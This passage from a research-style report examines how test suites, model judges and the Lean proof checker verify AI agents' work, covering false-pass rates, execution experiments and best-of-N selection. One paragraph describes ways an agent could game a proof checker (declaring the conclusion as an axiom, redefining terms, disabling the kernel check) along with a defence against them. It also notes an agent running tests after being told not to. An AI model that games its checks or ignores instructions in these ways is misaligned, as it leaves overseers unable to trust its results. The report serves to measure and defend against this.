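| 10% | 71% | 80% |
| 20% | 67% | 77% |
| 40% | 55% | 67% |
| 60% | 29% | 40% |

With few false passes and many false fails, the agent is better than its score. As the false-pass rate rises, the estimate becomes more sensitive to errors in that rate. In the column with 5% false fails, raising the false-pass rate from 10% to 20% lowers the estimate by 4 points, but raising it from 40% to 60% lowers the estimate by 26. If the two error rates add up to nearly 100%, the tests accept correct and wrong patches about equally often, so the score contains almost no information about the agent.

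The false-pass rate is the share of all wrong patches that pass the original tests, so it differs from the 20% of passing patches that *SWE-ABS* rejected. The top 30 agents made 15,000 attempts in total, of which 11,041 passed and 3,959 failed. If the stronger tests are right, and the original tests rejected no correct patches, then 6,143 attempts were wrong and 2,184 of those passed, which gives a false-pass rate of about 36%. Putting 20% into the formula by mistake would give an average true success rate of 67%, when these figures imply 59%.

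METR's adjustment is a special case of the same formula. Dividing by 0.68 treats the maintainers as a verifier that rejects 32% of good patches and never accepts a bad one. If they sometimes approved bad patches, the true gap between the agents' test scores and the quality of their work would be larger than 24 points.

The formula is exact when both rates come from a representative sample of the agent's own patches on the same tasks, but it can be badly wrong when they come from somewhere else. An agent that makes subtle mistakes will get more of them past the tests than one that makes crude mistakes, and training against weak tests can raise the false-pass rate further. The rates also differ between tasks. In *UTBoost*, Django and SymPy accounted for 83% of the wrong patches the new tests caught in SWE-bench Verified, so an average rate from that benchmark may be far off for a project with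 better or worse tests.

Correcting Claude Opus 5's 97% on SWE-bench Verified for 5% false fails and 20% false passes gives a true success rate of 103%, which is impossible, so at least one of those error rates must be wrong for this model. To score 97%, it must also have passed most of the tests that Aggarwal and Hu flagged as too strict. It may have inferred the unstated details from the surrounding code or remembered them from training, but the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

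The formula doesn't correct for copied fixes, and whoever uses it must decide what counts as success. Of the four passing patches that METR reviewed in 2025, three succeeded if the core function only has to work, but none did if the project must be able to merge the patch unchanged.

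## What running tests adds while an agent works

An agent can use the tests it runs while working to improve its patch, but hidden tests come too late for that. Tao and colleagues give an example from Django, in which the code had to check the type of an argument called `real_apps`. The agent's first patch ran the check only `if real_apps`, which skipped empty lists because Python treats them as false. A test that supplied an empty list failed because the code didn't raise an error. The agent read the failure message, changed the condition to `if real_apps is not None` and passed the test on the next run.

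Most coding agents repeat this cycle of editing, running, reading the error and revising. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 7,745 public records of agents working on SWE-bench tasks and found an average of 8.8 test runs per task. The averages ranged from 2.0 for GPT-5.2 in mini-SWE-agent to 18.7 for Claude 4 Sonnet in the OpenHands harness.

How much a test run can add depends on who wrote the test. A project's existing tests, such as the 494 that Django had for its login code, come from its developers and usually reveal only what a patch has broken. To check that the bug is gone, the agent has to write its own test based on its reading of the bug report. If the agent overlooks empty lists when writing the patch, its test will probably omit them too, and will pass. Tao and colleagues try to avoid this by having a separate agent write the test without seeing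 the patch, but both agents can still misread the report in the same way.

### Repairing bugs without running code

Lin and colleagues came close to isolating the verifier's effect by changing only each agent's access to code execution while keeping its model and harness the same. Three agents each attempted 200 tasks under five levels of access, for a total of 3,000 attempts. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much weaker open-weight model. The tasks were the first 100 in SWE-bench Verified and the first 100 in SWE-bench Lite, another subset of the original benchmark.

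At the strictest level, the researchers told the agent not to run tests or project scripts, and they left out the software the project needed to run. The agent could still search, read and edit files, and try simple Python commands. Two levels limited it to one or three test runs. A fourth allowed unlimited runs but asked the agent to consider their cost, and the fifth had no restrictions. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 200.

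| Agent | No execution | Budget of one | Budget of three | Reminder of cost | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 127 | 125 | 127 | 130 | 131 |
| Codex | 147 | 140 | 142 | 142 | 148 |
| OpenCode | 20 | 31 | 18 | 22 | 20 |

The two commercial agents together solved 279 of 400 tasks with unrestricted execution and 274 without any, a difference of 1.25 percentage points. They solved 21 tasks only with execution and 16 only without it, a gap of about the size chance would produce. A rough 95% interval based on those counts runs from 2 points in favour of forbidding execution to 4 points in favour of allowing it, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from execution. Lin and colleagues also tested whether the two conditions were equivalent to within 5 points, and could establish this for only one of six pairings of agent and benchmark.

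Despite the ban, Claude Code tried to run tests about 0.8 times per task, and nearly half of those attempts gave it a usable result. When the researchers blocked the test commands outright, it solved 63 of the 100 Verified tasks, compared with 67 when unrestricted. A four-point gain would be useful, but 100 tasks are too few to distinguish it from zero. Running code probably helped these two agents by a few points at most.

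The budgets weren't real limits either. With a budget of one run, OpenCode ran tests 11 to 13 times per task, about as often as when unrestricted, yet it got its best results in that condition. Lin and colleagues suggest that test output otherwise crowded its small context window, but this is hard to reconcile with such similar numbers of runs. The middle columns are better evidence about how agents respond to prompts than about the value of a second or third test.

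Execution had a clearer effect on token use and running time. Without it, Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens and took about half as long, while Codex used only 1% to 13% fewer tokens.

### Why the tests changed so little

The commercial agents could usually find the fault by reading the code. On tasks they solved both with and without execution, they edited a correct file more than 95% of the time in either condition. They also made only one edit in more than half of their attempts, so there was often no later edit that a test result could have guided.

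The agents' own tests often failed to reveal that a patch was wrong. Among the wrong patches that an agent had tested, 81% of Claude Code's and all of Codex's had passed at least one test run. The figure for OpenCode was 11%, because its model could rarely get even its own tests to pass. These figures include runs of old, unrelated tests, and a patch that passed one run may have failed others, so the agents weren't necessarily confident in all of these patches.

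Lin and colleagues reject the idea that execution matters more for complicated bugs. Part of their evidence is that, on Verified tasks whose human fix changed four or more separate blocks of code, Claude Code solved six without execution and three with it. But there were only 13 such tasks, far too few to settle the question.

Memory is another possible explanation for the small effect, since a model that saw the fix in training has less need to run tests to find one. Lin and colleagues found that Claude Code produced identical patches with and without execution in 24% of cases, and Codex in 1%. Word-for-word recall is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation, but a model can remember what a fix did without remembering its exact text. They also point out that Qwen2.5-Coder's training data predates SWE-bench Verified. However, Verified is a selection from the 2023 benchmark, whose fixes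 were already public, and the Qwen agent solves only a tenth of the tasks, so it is a poor test of whether memory helped the other agents.

### Tests that agents write for themselves

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines a narrower habit, writing new test files. Under mini-SWE-agent's standard instructions, GPT-5.2 wrote test files for 2.4% of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and solved 71.8% of them. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote test files for 97.6% of the tasks and solved 63.4%. Comparing two different models can't show whether the tests helped, so Chen and colleagues changed the instructions, asking two models to write test files and two others not to.

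| Model | New instruction | Tasks where the model complied by changing its habit | Solved before | Solved after | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93% | 359 | 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 37% | 371 | 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 68% | 317 | 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 75% | 300 | 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 |

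None of the changes is statistically significant. The intervals for Kimi and DeepSeek include losses of around 6 points, and Chen and colleagues avoid calling the conditions equally effective. On the 373 tasks where DeepSeek stopped writing test files, it lost 49 solutions and gained 28. That hints at some benefit from its tests, although this comparison excludes the tasks where the instruction didn't change what the model did. Each task had only one run per prompt, and some of the original runs used a slightly different version of the harness.

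Agents that couldn't write test files in the experiment could still check their work in most other ways, such as running the project's own tests or trying out a patch with a short command. Much of what the agents put in their test files also wasn't testing in the usual sense. On tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 statements that printed a value and only five that checked one. A printed value helps only if the model recognizes that it is wrong, so this kind of check still depends on the model's own judgment, as the home-made script did in the username example.

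Writing fewer test files saved a good deal of money, cutting input tokens by 49% for Kimi and 33% for DeepSeek. A buyer might accept a slightly lower success rate for that saving, but these results can't rule out a drop large enough to matter.

Some of the cost comes from checking work that is already finished. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded agent runs and graded the patch at each step. After one of its test runs passed, Qwen3.6-27B ran another 18 commands on average, which made up 42% of the cost of those agent runs in mini-SWE-agent. In 80% to 87% of those agent runs, it submitted the patch it already had. Stopping the agent after the same patch had passed twice saved 23% of the cost and lowered the success rate by 1.0 point, but Yang and colleagues couldn't rule out a loss of more than 2 points.

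Continuing to work after tests passed was more useful in SWE-agent than in mini-SWE-agent. The same model went on to change its patch in 40% of the SWE-agent runs that a stopping rule would have ended, compared with 10% in mini-SWE-agent. Stopping early lowered the score by 2.8 points in SWE-agent and 0.3 points in mini-SWE-agent. With another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the later changes broke more patches than they repaired.

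A commercial system called Leni, which does multi-step office work, shows a similarly small gain outside coding. It scored 91.25% on 400 spreadsheet tasks, 11 points above its base model, but its verification step contributed only about 1.5 points. Most of the rest came from the harness, from routing tasks to suitable models and from specialist models. The verifier caught about 20% of errors, and the system fixed about 75% of those, so it corrected roughly 15% of all errors. If about 10% of the answers were wrong before checking, that comes to 1.5 points. The figure therefore fits a comparison of the full system with and without its verification step. At the same rates, a verifier added to the base model, which got nearly 20% of the answers wrong, would have gained about 3 points. (When the main model checked its own answers instead, most of the corrections disappeared.)

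### When someone else supplies the test

Tao and colleagues varied the quality of the test while keeping the agent the same. After the agent wrote a patch, the harness ran a fixed test on it and allowed up to five revisions. The test came from the same model, a stronger model or the benchmark's hidden tests. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

| Agent's model and benchmark | No added test | Test by the same model | Hidden tests |
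|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-35B, SWE-bench Verified | 61.2 | 57.3 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Verified | 81.5 | 85.7 | 89.7 |
| GPT-5.6, SWE-Bench Pro | 61.6 | 62.3 | 73.4 |

Qwen did worse with its own tests than with none. Only 22% of its tests failed on the buggy code and passed on the human fix, as a good test should, so the agent often revised its patch to satisfy a mistaken requirement. GPT-5.6's tests met that standard 88% of the time. With the same agent, harness and revision limit, switching from Qwen's tests to GPT-5.6's raised the score by 8 points, to 65.3%.

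GPT-5.6's own tests gave it about half the benefit of the hidden tests on SWE-bench Verified but almost none on SWE-Bench Pro. Tao and colleagues suggest that one test covers too little of a Pro task, which typically has three hidden tests for the new behaviour instead of one. Another likely reason is that many Pro tests check unstated requirements, which the agent can learn from the hidden tests' feedback but not from its own testing, however careful.

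The gains from hidden tests are therefore poor estimates of what feedback adds in ordinary use. They come partly from access to the grader's requirements and partly from choosing among several attempts, since the harness submits the first patch that passes. Still, the gains are much larger than the differences that Lin and colleagues or Chen and colleagues found, and the most obvious reason is that the hidden tests contained information the agent didn't have.

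### Twenty requests in a row

Single bug fixes also don't show what happens when an agent builds on its own mistakes. In *BUILT ON BROKEN ASSUMPTIONS (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten models 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request began in a fresh conversation, with the code left by the previous one. They ran hidden tests after every request but told the agent nothing about them and never added them to the project. On average, the final code passed every test in 51% of attempts.

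The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but a passing run was only weak evidence that a submission would pass the request's hidden tests. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions, which implies a failure rate of about 9% for those without a passing run.

A chain from cleo, a Python library for command-line programs, illustrates the problem. Request 8 added three decorators, which are labels placed above a function to change how it behaves. Two of them had to register a command even when used alone. Request 9 asked for the three to work together. GPT-5.6 no longer had the earlier conversation, and it concluded that because the decorators were new, there was no earlier behaviour to preserve. It rewrote them, and all 41 visible application tests passed. Two hidden tests from request 8 failed because a decorator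 used alone no longer registered anything.

If those two tests had been in the project, the agent could have seen them fail before it submitted. Cuadron and Gupta tested this in a separate comparison that started from correct code. They let the agent run the tests for earlier requests but hid the tests for the new one. Success on the new request rose by 4 to 5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. Both models already succeeded about 93% to 95% of the time without the visible tests, so adding them removed most of the remaining failures.

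Some of that gain came from names and conventions in the old tests that happened to be needed for the next request. In two other models' runs, technical differences between the conditions made the effect impossible to interpret. The setup is still closer to normal practice than giving an agent the hidden tests for its current task, because developers usually leave tests for finished work in the project.

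Telling an agent to test more carefully doesn't seem to be a substitute for giving it external tests. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, Luu asked GPT-5.6 Sol to implement Zstd, a data-compression format, in the programming language Rust. He compared 26 prompts, running each one 80 times at each of two effort settings. The prompts recommended methods such as writing tests first, feeding the program random input or proving parts of it correct. No method stood out, and the prompt with no extra instructions did well above average.

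The agents often used a method's tools without getting its benefits. Some proved properties that had little to do with whether the program worked. One test of a feature that reads four data streams supplied four identical streams, so it couldn't detect a program that mixed them up. Luu's comparison suggests that the weakness is in the tests these agents choose to write, and that naming a better method isn't enough to correct it. The comparison doesn't measure the value of testing itself, since agents could test under every prompt.

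Even a little outside information can help. In another experiment, after each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the code. Completion rose from 51% to 59% on average, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. Starting a fresh conversation on the same broken code without the message didn't help. In tests with two models, naming the failing test once worked about as well as three rounds of the bare message. With two GPT models, a verifier that wrongly rejected one in ten correct submissions lowered completion by at most 2 points, but one that wrongly rejected half of them erased most of the gain.

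Checks matter more on long jobs because errors accumulate. An agent that gets 4% of requests wrong will complete 20 in a row without an error 44% of the time. If better tests cut the error rate to 2%, that rises to 67%. The experiment by Lin and colleagues could easily have missed a 2-point difference on single requests, but over 20 requests it grows to 23 points. In the real chains, a constant error rate for each model predicted its share of error-free chains to within 3 points. Mistakes also made later work harder. For the three models tested this way, the same requests failed 9 to 19 points more often on code containing an undetected error than on the developers' own code.

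Unfamiliar code probably increases the value of feedback too, but the evidence for this is less direct. The chains tested length and unfamiliarity together, because the agent had to work out its own earlier code from the files each time. Lin and colleagues used short tasks from public projects such as Django and SymPy, which were very likely in the models' training data. A model that has learned how a project behaves can often predict what a test would show. Repeating their experiment on a company's private code, with and without the tests its developers wrote, would show how much this prior learning explains the small effect they found.

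## Choosing among many attempts

On single bug fixes, the tests that coding agents chose to run added a few points at most. A verifier can add far more when an agent attempts the same task many times and the harness must submit one attempt. The success rate is then limited by the model's pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and how close it comes to that limit depends on the quality of the verifier.

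Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, showed how high that limit can be. They had the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct attempt each task in SWE-bench Lite 250 times. It solved 15.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 56% at least once in 250, while the best system of the time solved 43% in a single attempt. But Brown and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the 250 patches passed the hidden tests. A developer with a new bug has no hidden tests, so the extra 40 points exist only for someone who can recognise the right patch some other way. (Even the hidden tests were shaky. On 11.3% of the tasks, repeated runs on the same patch gave different results, though leaving those tasks out changed little.)

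In their mathematics experiments, raising the number of attempts per problem from 100 to 10,000 helped little without a good verifier. They drew 10,000 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. With 100 answers per problem, at least one was right for 82.9% of the problems, and with 10,000 this rose to 98.4%. They then tried to pick the right answer without the answer key. One method took the most common answer, another took the answer that a reward model (a model trained to score answers) rated highest, and a third combined the two. The method that gained the most from the extra answers went from solving 40.5% of the problems to 41.4%.

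Some of the right answers were probably lucky guesses. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, got only 0.27% of its answers right but found the right answer to 57% of the MATH problems at least once in 10,000 tries. Luck is a poor explanation for the right answers of a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Brown and colleagues read 105 of its grade-school math solutions that reached the expected final answer, and more than 90% of them followed sound steps. So the solutions usually contained evidence that they were right, but the selection methods failed to use it.

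### Why voting stalls

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem in 30% of its attempts, one particular wrong answer in 40%, and various other answers in the rest. In 20 attempts, the right answer almost certainly appears at least once, but that wrong answer usually appears more often, and in a thousand attempts it practically always does. Choosing the most common answer by vote therefore lowers the success rate from 30% to roughly zero as the number of attempts grows. On problems where the right answer is the most common one, voting raises the success rate towards 100%.

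Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call the resulting limit the modal ceiling. It is the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right, and they find that voting reaches it within a few dozen attempts. After that, more attempts can still raise pass@k by producing rare right answers, but voting never selects those answers.

### The ceiling set by false passes

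Tests can do better than a vote because they can accept a rare correct patch and reject a common wrong one. Their weakness is that they also accept some wrong patches. Suppose that a share p of attempts is correct, and that the verifier accepts a share t of the correct attempts and a share f of the wrong ones, so f is the false-pass rate. The harness submits one of the accepted attempts at random. Correct accepted attempts make up p·t of the total, and wrong accepted attempts make up (1 − p)·f, so

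chance that an accepted answer is correct = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

If a verifier accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are correct still depends on how often the model is right. When the model is right 20% of the time, 1,000 attempts produce 200 correct answers, which all pass, and 800 wrong ones, of which 80 pass. About 71% of accepted answers (200 of 280) are then correct. When the model is right only 2% of the time, 20 correct answers and 98 wrong ones pass, so about 17% of accepted answers are correct.

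Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that the chance of submitting a correct answer after N attempts is this ceiling multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s is the chance that the verifier accepts any given attempt. N affects only the second factor, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one attempt. Extra attempts therefore make the harness more likely to have an answer to submit, but they don't make an accepted answer more likely to be correct. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which the harness submits a correct answer, assuming that all tasks are equally hard.

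| Attempts | Model right 20% of the time, 10% false passes | The same model, perfect verifier | Model right 2% of the time, 10% false passes | The same model, perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 58 | 67 | 8 | 10 |
| 10 | 69 | 89 | 12 | 18 |
| 50 | 71 | 100 | 17 | 64 |
| 250 | 71 | 100 | 17 | 99 |

The imperfect verifier does fairly well for both models with ten attempts or fewer, but with 250 it loses most of what the weaker model could have achieved with a perfect verifier.

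This happens because filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, which is 10 in this example. The stronger model starts with odds of 1 to 4 and ends with 10 to 4, while the weaker one starts with 1 to 49 and ends with 10 to 49. For the weaker model's accepted answers to be as reliable as the stronger model's, the verifier's false-pass rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.8%.

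False fails do less damage when false passes are rare. If f is zero, every accepted answer is correct, and wrongly rejecting good answers only increases the number of attempts needed. A proof checker comes close to this, which is why repeated sampling suits formal mathematics so well.

### Weak tests and strengthened tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), using HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises. They used each set's original tests as the verifier, and used much more thorough tests that other researchers had already written to judge whether solutions were correct. One exercise asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

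Weaker models had a larger share of accepted programs that failed the thorough tests. For several weak models, accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts without a verifier, and no number of attempts could close that gap.

Late attempts are especially risky because tasks differ in difficulty. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, Stroebl and colleagues describe 58% of the tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and the rest as hard, with a 13% chance. The original tests accept every correct program and about a quarter of wrong ones. The table shows what these figures imply if the harness stops at the first accepted program. All columns except the last are percentages of all tasks.

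| Attempt | Tasks still open | Correct program accepted | Wrong program accepted | Accepted programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 56 | 11 | 84% |
| Second | 33 | 8 | 6 | 58% |
| Third | 18 | 3 | 4 | 42% |

By the third attempt, few easy tasks remain, and a newly accepted program is more likely to be wrong than right. If shipping a wrong program does as much harm as shipping a correct one does good, the harness should stop after two attempts, even if further attempts are free. In the experiments, when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models. When the harm was greater still, the best number was sometimes zero.

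These models are old, and the original tests were unusually limited, so the exact numbers won't apply to current coding agents. The mechanism should still apply, since many wrong patches pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified too.

Iyengar reanalysed the same data and measured the false-pass rate, the share of wrong programs that the tests accepted. On HumanEval, it rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This is consistent with the finding of Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong. A strong model's mistakes pass the tests more often, but it makes far fewer of them. If, for illustration, the strong model is right 85% of the time and the weak one 10%, these false-pass rates mean that 95% of the strong model's accepted programs are correct, compared with 88% of the weak model's. A team that upgrades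 its model should therefore measure its verifier's false-pass rate again, because the old figure will probably be too low.

Adding tests lowers the false-pass rate only if the new tests catch mistakes that the existing ones miss. *Verification Trap* (2026) examined coding tasks with false premises, where the verifier wrote its own tests and used them to choose among 64 programs. Raising the number of tests from 5 to 30 hardly changed how often it chose a wrong program over a correct one on one benchmark, and helped only modestly on another. Tests that share a mistaken assumption will tend to pass the same wrong program.

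### What selection recovers now

When a task has no ready-made test suite, several recent methods use language models to choose among attempts. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) has Gemini 2.5 Flash compare attempts in pairs. An ordinary model judge gives each attempt a single score, and two attempts often tie. This method instead averages 20 possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigns to it, so a slight preference still affects the result.

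In one example, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its output. In one attempt, it waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. In another, it stopped waiting and compared them on an altered copy of the database, which didn't establish that the outputs matched. Over 100 trials, a judge scoring from 1 to 5 rated the two attempts equally 88 times. The averaged score was higher for the correct attempt in 77 trials and for the wrong one in 23.

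In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored each project and wrote a checklist for a good patch. GPT-5 then graded 16 patches per task against the checklist without running any code. The checklists raised Qwen3-32B's score to 40.6%, compared with 33.6% from running tests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined 33 reward models and model judges in a system called Weaver, which estimates how reliable each one is, mostly from how they agree and disagree, and gives the better ones more weight. They tested it on mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions with short answers. The weighting mattered, because a plain average of ten leading reward models scored 69.1%, barely better than taking the first answer.

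The table compares the three methods. All figures are percentages, and the last column shows how much of the gap between a typical attempt and a perfect choice each method closed.

| Method and task | Attempts | Typical attempt | Chosen attempt | Perfect choice | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwok and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 76.1 | 78.2 | 84.4 | 25 |
| Kwok and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5 | 83.1 | 86.5 | 92.1 | 38 |
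| Raghavendra and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-32B | 16 | 22.6 | 40.6 | 51.4 | 63 |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-Coder | 16 | 39.6 | 54.2 | 65.6 | 56 |
| Saad-Falcon and colleagues, four question sets | 100 | 68.4 | 87.7 | 91.9 | 82 |

The gains are smallest for the strongest agents, as expected, since they have less room to improve. The first row is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the three attempts came from three different models, and the best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 76.8% alone. Selection beat that model by 1.4 points, or seven of 500 tasks, while identical reruns of one agent can differ by 2 points or more. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the 3.4-point gain is three of 89 tasks. A larger test is more convincing. In a harness where a typical attempt succeeded 52.6% of the time, the same method reached 67.4% by choosing among 20 attempts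 per task.

Weaver's result may not carry over to other questions. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 72.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Iyengar applied Weaver's published scores to a larger set of GPQA questions, answered by an older Llama model, and got about 43%. A single call to a model judge got 46% to 49%. On MATH-500, Weaver's scores did better than the judges, reaching 86% to 93% compared with about 81%.

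Asking more judges has similarly uneven results. A third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 fooled at least six of eight judges, so a majority vote over nine calls was no better than a single call. On GPQA, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and a vote over nine calls added almost 5 points when there were 64 answers to choose from.

Sometimes it is best not to filter at all. When an agent made one attempt at each SWE-bench Verified task, rejecting patches that a model judge rated as probably wrong lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because this removed correct patches and there were no other attempts to replace them. Iyengar counts submitting nothing as a failure, so a team that would rather have no patch than a bad one might still want the filter. Iyengar recommends measuring the verifier on a small labelled sample before deciding how many attempts to make and how strictly to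 filter them. On new tasks, plans made this way came within a point of the best available, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

Independent attempts have limits even when a verifier can score them reliably. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter model a budget of 100 agents on 12 long tasks where a verifier could score every result. Ten teams of ten cooperating agents beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the tasks. At equal cost, the teams also beat a frontier model on half of the tasks. The gain came from the harness as well as the verifier, because agents in a team could build on each other's work.

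### Why the credit doesn't add up

To solve a task, the model has to produce a correct attempt and the verifier has to pick it out. The table uses the results for Qwen3-Coder, in percentages of tasks solved. The top row is zero because a verifier can't fix a bug by itself.

| | No verifier | Checklist verifier |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 39.6 | 54.2 |

If we add the model first and then the verifier, the model gets 39.6 points of credit and the verifier gets 14.6. If we add the verifier first, it gets no credit and the model gets all 54.2 points. Both calculations are correct. Their average, which game theorists call the Shapley value, gives the model 46.9 points and the verifier 7.3, but averaging is a convention for sharing credit and doesn't measure anything further about the agent.

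Comparing two models avoids the empty row, but the credit still doesn't add up. Replacing Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-Coder added 17.0 points without a verifier. Giving Qwen3-32B the verifier added 18.0. Doing both added 31.6 points, less than the sum of 35.0, because each improvement solved some tasks that the other would have solved anyway. (Qwen3-Coder was also allowed more steps per attempt, so not all of the 17.0 points came from the model.)

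A verifier's value can vary much more than this. With enough attempts, the verifier with a 10% false-pass rate adds about 15 points to a model that is right 2% of the time, 51 points to one that is right 20% of the time, and 9 points to one that is right 90% of the time. It helps most in the middle, where correct attempts are common enough to find but there are still many wrong ones to remove.

On the log-odds scale, which Bulut used to separate models from harnesses, filtering adds the logarithm of t/f to a model's score. This is 2.3 for all three of those models, but it stays the same across models only if the verifier's error rates do, and Iyengar found that they change with the model. If the original HumanEval tests accepted every correct program, they would add about 4.2 for Vicuna-7B and 1.2 for GPT-4o.

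Choosing among attempts can't help on tasks that the model never solves. Iyengar found that SWE-bench Verified had 26 tasks, out of 500, that none of 175 systems on its leaderboard had solved, so even a perfect choice among all of their patches would solve only 94.8% of the tasks. Some of those 26 tasks may have faulty tests, which could have rejected correct patches.

The zero in the top row also depends on the kind of verifier. A test suite can't write a patch, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote the checklists, solved 68% of a 50-task subset of the same benchmark when it ran as an agent in the same family of harness. Anyone with access to it would probably do better to have it fix the bug than help choose among Qwen3-Coder's patches. Much of the 14.6 points credited to the verifier therefore comes from another model's ability to understand the code. Kwok and colleagues provide a cleaner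 test of judging as a separate skill, because the judge in their main coding experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is older than the models whose work it judged. Selection added only 2 to 3 points in those experiments.

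## Mathematics with and without a proof checker

A mathematician can pose much the same problem to a model by asking for a number, a proof in ordinary words, or a proof that a computer can check step by step. The three versions may need similar ideas, but their verifiers make very different mistakes, so mathematics is a natural place to compare good verifiers with poor ones.

Checking a final answer against an answer key is easy and rarely gives the wrong result for a number, but it doesn't test the reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, report that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs, and often accept proofs that contain obvious errors. Most research questions are about whether a general statement is true, so there is no number to check, and mathematicians want the argument as well as the verdict.

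### How Lean checks a proof

Lean, the proof assistant behind most of the results below, is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Suppose we want to prove that the sum of two even numbers, a and b, is even. Lean expands "even" into its definition, so the proof starts with numbers m and n for which a = 2m and b = 2n, and must give a number whose double is a + b. That number is m + n. A small program called the kernel then confirms that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), using a rule of arithmetic already proved in Lean. The kernel would reject a proof that gave m + 1 instead.

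Longer proofs work the same way. The author usually writes high-level commands, which Lean turns into elementary steps. The kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms, earlier steps or theorems in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, regardless of how persuasive the proof sounds.

An agent can still try to get round the kernel by declaring the conclusion as a new axiom, redefining a term so that the statement becomes trivial, or switching off the kernel's check. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) prevent this in *FrontierMath Erdős* with a program called Comparator. It takes only the text of the proof from the agent, compares the statement with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. A wrong proof could then pass only because of a bug in the kernel, in Comparator or in the sealed environment around them.

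For a fixed formal statement, Lean's false-pass rate is close to zero, far lower than that of any test suite for code. False fails are more common. A model may have a correct argument that relies on a standard theorem missing from Mathlib, and proving that theorem in Lean can take more work than the argument itself. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that, for this reason, their Lean-based scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability.

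### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Some children share 12 candies and each gets four, so there are three children. The model that translated this problem into Lean left out the condition that each child gets four, so the formal statement required only that the answer divide 12. Lean accepted a valid proof that the answer was 3 and another valid proof that it was 6.

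Lin and colleagues turned this into a test. If a problem has only one right answer and Lean accepts two, the formal statement must be wrong. On competition problems, the test caught at least 6.1% of the statements that three open-weight models had written, and 1.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. (The first figure pools several rounds of testing, so the two aren't strictly comparable.)

The true rates are probably higher, because the test misses a wrong statement if only one answer is provable or if the prover fails to find a proof of the second. In the main run on the open-weight models' statements, the provers found an accepted proof of at least one answer for only 46% of the statements, and the test caught 5.4% of all the statements as wrong. So at least 12% of the statements with an accepted proof were wrong, which is the more relevant figure for someone who knows only that Lean accepted a proof.

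Model judges missed some of these errors. Lin and colleagues gave Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra the 225 statements that had failed the test, and both models judged 17 of them faithful. The models reversed those verdicts only after the researchers told them that Lean had accepted two answers.

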